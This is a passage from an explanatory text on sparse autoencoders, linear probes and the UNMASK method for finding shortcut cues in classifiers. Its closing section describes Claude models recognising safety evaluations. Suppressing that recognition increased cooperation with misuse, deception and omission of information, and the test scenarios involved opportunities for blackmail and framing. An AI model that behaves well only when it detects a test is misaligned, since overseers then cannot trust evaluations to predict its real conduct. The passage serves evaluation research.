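If latents correspond to meaningful properties, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a probe that uses every activation, and so should do better on data unlike its training data. Two groups tested this prediction in 2025 and found that it mostly failed.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks. Under ordinary conditions, the classifiers based on latents beat the best simple method in only 2.2% of tasks. They also changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating the texts, and the latent-based classifiers often performed worse than a simple probe.

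One task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent achieved an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the texts were translated into French. It was active for the English phrase but not at all for the French one, so the label "mentions of living rooms" was too broad. The researchers also asked a language model to pick out latents that looked spurious. Removing these raised the AUROC by 0.02 in this task and 0.05 in another, far less than it had fallen when the data changed. Most of the loss therefore came from latents that were relevant but too narrow.

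In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a strong simple method to compare them with. For instance, latents did better than the probe in 19.6% of tasks when they could use a whole text and the probe could use only its last token, but in 8.7% when the probe could also combine information from the whole text.

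At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the training data. A linear probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on this unfamiliar data. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but noticeably worse on unfamiliar data. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction were also less accurate, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority.

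*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found more mixed results when it tested whether a model's activations show that a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for probes. On other data, the results varied widely, and a few latents matched the probes.

Autoencoders were more useful for finding faults in the data. In Smith and colleagues' training data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before running the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the published comparison may understate what the autoencoder contributed.

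Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent for full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. But a simple probe could have led them to the same cue. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

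Papers from 2026 differ on what to do next. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes also fail on unfamiliar data when a layer represents more properties than it has activations. In the small example with two activations, a probe for nursing with weights (1, 0) gives the token about schools a value of 3, although that token is unrelated to nursing. The mistake would go unnoticed if the training data contained no texts about schools. The paper therefore recommends finding better ways to calculate the latents instead of giving up on them.

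Korznikov and colleagues are more doubtful. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. Such an autoencoder could easily miss a rare spurious feature.

They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These scored almost as well on standard tests as fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily people or models could interpret the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Like the random-weight tests for heatmaps, this suggests that a convincing label is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network uses.

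However, one of their baselines is less random than it sounds. Each direction can move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. It can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, so training can still change it considerably. The criticism also applies less to SHIFT than to a collection of labels, because SHIFT's main evidence is the change in the classifier's answers.

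### Finding shortcuts in the text itself

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for shortcuts in text classifiers without looking inside the network. Their main examples are BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). A network might use this word as a shortcut, but the odds ratio describes only the data.

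UNMASK starts by asking a language model to read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then screens them on examples where the cue contradicts the correct label. For a cue $b$ associated with label $k$, it measures

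$$r = P(\hat{y}=k \mid b \text{ present},\; y \neq k),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer and $y$ the correct one. The cue passes if this rate is significantly higher than the corresponding rate without the cue. In the invented hospital, the tag model would call all 50 healthy patients with a tag diseased, but none of the 450 without one.

Passing this test doesn't prove reliance, because sentences with "never" may also be harder or contain other misleading words. UNMASK therefore has a language model make a small edit that removes the cue without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect is

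$$\Delta p = p(k \mid \text{edited text}) - p(k \mid \text{original text}).$$

UNMASK counts the cue as a shortcut if the probability falls significantly, by more than three percentage points on average.

BERT relied on nine of the ten cues in the sentence data, and RoBERTa on six. The cues included words shared by both sentences, which suggested that one followed from the other, and negation, which suggested a contradiction. RoBERTa was unaffected by three contradiction cues that BERT used, although both networks had trained on the same data. Neither network relied on the cue that paired "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although its odds ratio was 10.01. A validator who ranked the cues by their association with the label would have put this unused cue near the top.

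For film reviews, UNMASK found that BERT relied on none of the 13 words it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the check works, because words of praise or complaint are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. But the edits had to preserve that opinion, so if one replaces "terrible" with "awful", the prediction should stay the same even in a network that relies heavily on negative words. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still have used them.

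The edits also don't always preserve the correct label; in a check of 100 edits, 94 did. When several cues occur in one text, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single cue. UNMASK can find only patterns that someone could write as a short program, so it can't find a general tone or style.

The search, the screening and the edits use only texts and the network's output probabilities. Only some of the repairs use internal activations. For a classifier of toxic comments, the researchers used the cues to form balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer on them. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with hand-labelled groups. In the sentence task, erasing the cues' directions from BERT's activations with LEACE lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, probably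 because those directions also carried information needed for the task.

### Models that recognise a test

Before releasing a language model, developers place it in staged situations to see whether it will deceive people or help with harmful requests. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the situation as a test, that recognition is a spurious feature, like a tag that a hospital prints on every test scan and no others.

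Anthropic reports using autoencoder latents and other internal tools to assess the behavior of its Claude Opus 4.6 model before release. It had done something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, latents related to tests, including one concerning AI safety, activated more often in the later stages of that model's training.

The researchers then suppressed the signal. One way to do this starts with pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a scenario as fiction and one that introduces it as real. The difference between their activations gives a direction $v$, and subtracting some of it from the activations $h$ while the model runs gives

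$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Sonnet 4.5 then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and sometimes gave misaligned responses more often.

Later models showed a similar pattern, but its size depended on the behaviour:

- **Claude Opus 4.6:** *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 System Cards* reports that suppression tended to increase misaligned behaviour, and that one direction made the model significantly more willing to cooperate with harmful requests.
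- **Claude Mythos Preview:** hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports more cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception and on attempts to gain power. Even with the signal suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.
- **Claude Opus 4.7:** The same kind of suppression had a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest.

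These experiments are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a latent labelled "test". They suggest that some of the models' good behaviour depended on the suppressed directions. It is less certain that the behaviour depended on recognising a test, because a direction can represent several things at once. A latent for AI safety might be active in tests because they raise safety questions. Suppressing it could make a model less careful in general, even if the model had not recognised that it was in a test.

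Changing the activations can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the direction's meaning. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios normally and in 6% after suppression. If an equally large change in a random direction raised the rate to 5%, most of the increase would come from the disturbance. If suppression left the rate unchanged, that would not be conclusive either, because information about the test could be spread over directions that nobody suppressed. A model may also still recognise the test after it stops mentioning it.

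The company that developed Claude Haiku 4.5 chose not to report full results from one set of tests, which gave the model opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. It made this choice because the model often said it was in a test, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. The tests were also variations on only three scenarios, so the company expected the model to recognise them even when it did not say so.

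Outside testers usually can't suppress features, because they have no access to the activations. They could borrow UNMASK's approach and rewrite a scenario to remove whatever makes it look staged, then compare how the model behaves in the two versions. This would work for an implausible company name or an overly convenient opportunity for blackmail, but only if the testers could identify the cue and remove it without weakening the temptation.
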